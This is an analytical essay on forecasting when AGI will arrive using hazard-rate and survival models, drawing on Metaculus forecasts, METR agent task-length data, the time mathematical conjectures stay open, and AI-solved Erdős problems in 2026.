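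The same rule limits how likely a forecaster can think it is that their probability will rise sharply. If a probability is now *c*, the chance that it will one day reach *x* times *c* can't be more than 1/*x*, or the average of its possible future values would exceed *c*. Someone who in 2020 gave AGI by 2035 a 2% chance should have thought it at most 4% likely that they would ever raise this to 50%. If they have since done so, either the evidence was very surprising or the 2% was too low. Similarly, someone who fully expects to move their date earlier after seeing next year's AI models should move it now.

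### How published dates have moved

The median forecasts on two long-running Metaculus questions about general AI show how a crowd of forecasters has changed its mind. Anthony (2020) wrote the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which requires a single system that can do things a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include solving the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance test, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has four conditions and also requires general robotic abilities.

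| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | About 2070 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| July or August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's own list of questions. They are uncertain because another reading for the same day gives August 2028 and October 2032. The March figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

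Waiting can't explain the large shifts to earlier dates, because a hazard rate is never negative and so the formula never moves a median date earlier. The Decoder reported that the median date for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about one year. The forecasters, or the new people who joined them, must have been responding to something other than AGI's absence. January 2026 has since passed with the question still open, but a median forecast leaves about a 50% chance of a later date.

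Between December 2024 and October 2025, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 310 days later in 313 days. That is almost exactly the one day per day expected under a constant hazard, and a critic could call it an example of the receding promise. But the match doesn't show that waiting caused the shift, because bad news about progress also moves dates later, and there was some at the time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that analysts came to expect slower progress once they realised, as Ord had argued, that most of the recent gains came from longer thinking.

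80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than those forecast a year earlier.

For the harder question, the spread of the forecast allows a better test. In August 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% probability to dates before the end of November 2027, 50% to dates before July 2032, and 75% to dates before December 2041. If the probability was spread evenly within each of those periods, about 10% of the total fell on dates that had passed by late July 2026. Waiting alone should then have moved the median from July 2032 to about the middle of 2034. The actual median was well before that, whether it was November 2030 or October 2032. A forecast date can therefore move three months later over a year even when the evidence has made forecasters more optimistic.

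The test is rough because the crowd of forecasters changed and some may not have updated their answers. In July 2026, Metaculus's list gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of existing by 23 September, less than two months away, which suggests that part of the forecast was out of date.

Following the same people over time avoids the problem of a changing group of forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks well-known forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI both forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's dates have since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Both have seen the same years pass without AGI, so elapsed time can't explain why their forecasts moved in opposite directions.

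Press reports are a poor guide to changes in forecasts. After newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the coverage contained substantial errors.

Surveys of AI researchers have shifted too. Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Forethought reports that the expected wait fell by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The waits were decades long, so the year that passed between surveys explains only a small part of the drop. But the commenter who criticised Amodei also cites a survey in which the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on shorter-term questions, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2081.

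A forecast with explicit inputs can also be useful after it has gone wrong. Ajeya Cotra based hers on how much computing power AGI might need and how quickly companies could obtain it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall. Her largest error was assuming that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Correcting that error moves her forecast earlier, even though AGI has not arrived.

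## What one unfinished wait can and cannot show

The forecasts so far all depend on whether AGI's hazard rate is rising, constant or falling. Seventy years without AGI is evidence about the total hazard over that period, but all three patterns can fit it equally well.

Statisticians call an unfinished wait right-censored. They compare models by likelihood, which is how probable each model made the observations. If a wait ends at time *T*, its likelihood is the density *f*(*T*), which equals the hazard rate *h*(*T*) multiplied by the survival probability *S*(*T*). If the wait is still going on at *T*, its likelihood is *S*(*T*) alone, without the factor *h*(*T*), the present hazard rate that a forecaster wants to know.

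### Three hazard curves with the same survival probability

Suppose that three forecasters in 1956 each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, and that they all used the formula

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/70)^*k*)

but with different values of *k*. Engineers call this a Weibull distribution. Its hazard rate is

*h*(*t*) = *k* × (ln 2 / 70) × (*t*/70)^(*k*−1)

which rises if *k* is above 1, stays constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1.

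| Hazard | Yearly rate at year 10 | Yearly rate at year 70 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (*k* = 2) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 19% | 2055 |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9% | 2096 |
| Falling (*k* = 1/2) | 1.3% | 0.5% | 5% | 2236 |

Under all three curves, the chance of seventy years without AGI was 50%. By Bayes' rule, someone who was undecided between them in 1956 should be exactly as undecided now. Yet the chance of AGI next year differs fourfold across the curves, and the median arrival date differs by 181 years.

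The wait counts against models with a large total hazard, which is the area under the hazard curve from 1956 to 2026. *S*(70) depends only on this total, and the larger it is, the less likely such a long wait becomes. Under a constant hazard of 5% a year, for example, the chance of waiting this long is only 3%. But the total that fits best is zero, because the wait has a probability of 100% if AGI could not have arrived in that time. Any forecast that gives AGI a chance of arriving therefore needs a reason other than the wait.

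Even AGI's arrival would be only weak evidence about the shape of the hazard curve. If AGI came tomorrow, the likelihood of each curve would be its current hazard rate multiplied by the same 50% chance of no arrival until now. Someone who had thought the rising and falling curves equally likely would then assign the rising one a probability of 80%.

Many similar waits would be far more informative than one. If a thousand projects all followed the same one of the three curves, about 500 would have succeeded by year 70, whichever curve it was. But by year 35, about 159 would have succeeded if the hazard were rising, 293 if it were constant and 387 if it were falling.

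### How AI agents fail at long tasks

Having many cases doesn't always settle the shape of the hazard curve either. One example is a dispute about AI agents, where the event is a failure and time means how long a skilled person would need for the task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained METR's results by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and that agents fail the whole task if they fail any part.

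A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success rates fit the model less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and at more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. Ord gives the predicted rate for the twelve-hour tasks as 6.25%, but a constant hazard predicts 0.4%, so the mismatch is larger than he thought.

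In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. By then, analysts had fitted Weibull curves to the data. According to Zhao, the fits gave *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, which suggests that the hazard falls as the work proceeds.

Zhao argues that such curves can't show this. The tasks in METR's set differ in difficulty, so the average hazard falls even if the hazard within each task is constant, as with the fast and slow projects. Zhao proves that falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks can all produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable mix of difficulties. Ord himself had mentioned the problem in a 2025 footnote.

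Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its one-hour tasks. It might have a 50% chance at every task, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest. One run of each task gives the same success rate in both cases. With two runs, the agent succeeds both times at 25% of the tasks in the first case and at 50% in the second.

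Zhao uses this to test the shape of the hazard. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk of failure as one run of an equally hard two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the two short runs have the same risk as a single task of less than two hours. If the hazard falls, they have the same risk as a single task of more than two hours. In Zhao's model, the length of that single task is 2^(1/*k*) hours, which is 1.4 hours for *k* = 2 (a rising hazard) and four hours for *k* = 1/2 (a falling one).

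Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard in METR's data for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the matching length was below two hours, which points towards a rising hazard. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models give the same result when Zhao uses all the tasks, but none does when he uses only the tasks for which METR timed people instead of estimating how long they would take.

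The test assumes that runs are independent and that every task length has the same mix of easy and hard tasks, and the data can't confirm either assumption. A rising hazard might also mean only that human working time roughly measures how hard a task is for AI. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, although he checked the results himself. The negative point, that the success curve alone doesn't show whether the hazard falls within a task, is more secure.

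Nobody can repeat the search for AGI. A second run would need another world that started with the same knowledge in 1956 and had no contact with ours. Rival AI companies aren't independent runs, because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use similar chips. Once one of them built AGI, the others would learn a great deal from its success. Past inventions were separate tasks, so differences in difficulty affect any comparison with them.

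### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Other projects can still provide some evidence about the shape. Mathematical conjectures, one of Davidson's reference classes, are useful because people usually know when a conjecture was proposed and when it was settled.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. To include the unsolved conjectures, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for data that includes unfinished waits.

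Ten conjectures can illustrate the method. If mathematicians settle one after five years, 9/10 remain open. Suppose two others are still open but less than twenty years old, so nobody knows whether they will last that long. That leaves seven under observation at year twenty. If mathematicians settle one of those that year, 6/7 remain open, and the estimated chance of a conjecture staying open for more than twenty years is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. The two young conjectures count for as long as anyone has observed them. Leaving out every open conjecture would make the typical wait look much too short.

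AI Impacts' curve is close to a constant hazard of about 0.6% a year, which gives a half-life of 117 years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 open. They also found that a constant hazard fits, but their rate was 1% a year, which implies a half-life of 69 years. They allowed for the growing number of conjectures. They also fitted their models only to waits of at least twenty years, because they suspected that many shorter ones were missing.

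Even 144 cases were too few for Hisano and Sornette to establish that the hazard rate is constant. Three other kinds of distribution fitted the data about as well. One was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. With their parameter values, its hazard rate rises to about 1.2% a year in the third decade, then falls to 0.6% by year 200. The difference between this and a constant hazard rate matters when judging whether to expect a proof of a very old conjecture.

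A constant hazard for the whole group would also not mean that each conjecture has a constant hazard. Because some conjectures are harder than others, the variance identity implies that the group's hazard can stay constant only if the individual hazards are rising on average. They may well have risen, since the number of mathematicians has grown.

Both samples leave out most conjectures. Bergal suggests that people may more readily remember old conjectures that were eventually solved, that recent solutions are easier to remember, and that difficult conjectures are more likely to become famous. The first two effects would make typical waits look shorter than they were, and the third would make them look longer. A list can also wrongly record a conjecture as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), write that some problems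 in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions may have been solved decades ago in largely forgotten papers. In practice, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched online and found no solution.

Hisano and Sornette's forecast shows how easy it is to overlook the years already spent waiting. In 2012, they estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem, which dates from 1971, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A hazard of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same hazard gives only 11% over the remaining twelve years. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but the hazard would have had to average more than 4% a year to give 41% in twelve years.

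### When a new method changes the hazard

In 2026, long-open problems began to be solved much faster than any of these curves would predict. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) says the announcement shook the mathematical world.

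In August, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 open ones that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. In further attempts, most with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

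By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At 1% a year, we would expect about one solution every year and a half. Seventeen in less than three months is about a hundred times as fast.

The problems' ages don't explain the change. Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 and proved another from 1962. Someone using AI Impacts' curve at the end of 2025 would have given each a 0.6% chance of being settled in 2026. Their hazard rose because mathematicians had a new way to search, and no one could have predicted that rise from the length of the wait or the record of earlier conjectures.

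Bloom chose the problems in advance, so the record includes failures as well as successes. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complains that announcements of AI results in mathematics usually leave out the failures. Still, a hundredfold rise on this list may not apply to mathematics in general. OpenAI and others put unusual effort into Erdős problems, so some of the rise came from more attempts rather than better ones.

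The repeated attempts also show how much the problems differ. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, and failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. If its two successes out of 68 reflected about a 3% chance on each attempt at any problem, six successes out of six would happen less than once in a billion times. Evidently Astra could solve some of the problems at that budget, but not most of them. At least twelve of the problems that Astra had not solved by September were solved by the end of October, so even repeated failure by one method was weak evidence of what another could do.

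AI research could change in a similar way. If a new method made AGI much easier to build, the hazard could rise sharply in a single year, whatever its shape had been since 1956. The Erdős results are only weak evidence that this is happening, because AI is particularly good at problems where a computer can check the answer, and people don't agree on what would count as AGI.

### Which event ends the wait?

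A hazard model requires an event that either has or hasn't happened by a given date. The verification of a proof is such an event, but the arrival of AGI may not be. In September 2026, commentators disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was already AGI.

Two forecasters who agree about everything Astra can do could still draw different conclusions about the hazard if only one of them counts it as AGI. For the one who does, the wait ended after seventy years, so the likelihood of each model is the density *f*(70). With the curves in the first table, this multiplies by four the forecaster's odds on the rising curve over the falling one. For the other forecaster, the wait is unfinished, which favours neither curve.

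Metaculus avoids some of this trouble by naming tests in its two questions about general AI. In July 2026, the median date for the harder question was three to four years later than for the easier one. Forecasters on the same site, with access to the same news, gave different dates mainly because the questions describe different events.

The easier question relies on named tests, so it could stay open just because nobody has put one system through every test, even if separate systems could pass them all. The extra wait would then be weak evidence about what AI can do. A system could also pass the tests while lacking other abilities that people expect of AGI.

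Small changes in wording can matter even more than changes in the tests. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. It was 69 years later, so at least one set of forecasts was badly wrong.

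Forecasters can also confuse AGI with a takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. A commenter on *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* argues that if human-like AI arrives and no takeoff follows soon afterwards, people should greatly lower their estimate of the chance that one will ever happen. Before human-like AI arrives, the absence of a takeoff is much weaker evidence, because the conditions for one have not been met. The years since 1956 therefore count differently as evidence about AGI and about a takeoff.

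The same commenter raises the possibility of observer selection: if AGI killed everyone, nobody would be left to record its arrival. If the hazard rate is either 5% or 1% a year, seventy years without AGI are normally about sixteen times as likely at the lower rate. But if AGI would certainly kill everyone, anyone alive after seventy years would see an unfinished wait at either rate, so seeing one would be no evidence about which rate is right. If AGI would kill everyone with a probability of 90%, people alive after seventy years would be about four times as likely to see an unfinished wait at the lower rate. Other people would object that being alive is itself evidence, since survival is more likely at the lower rate, and that counting it restores the full factor of sixteen. The commenter admits to finding this kind of reasoning confusing. Any correction for observer selection applies only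 to years in which research could have produced an AGI capable of killing everyone.
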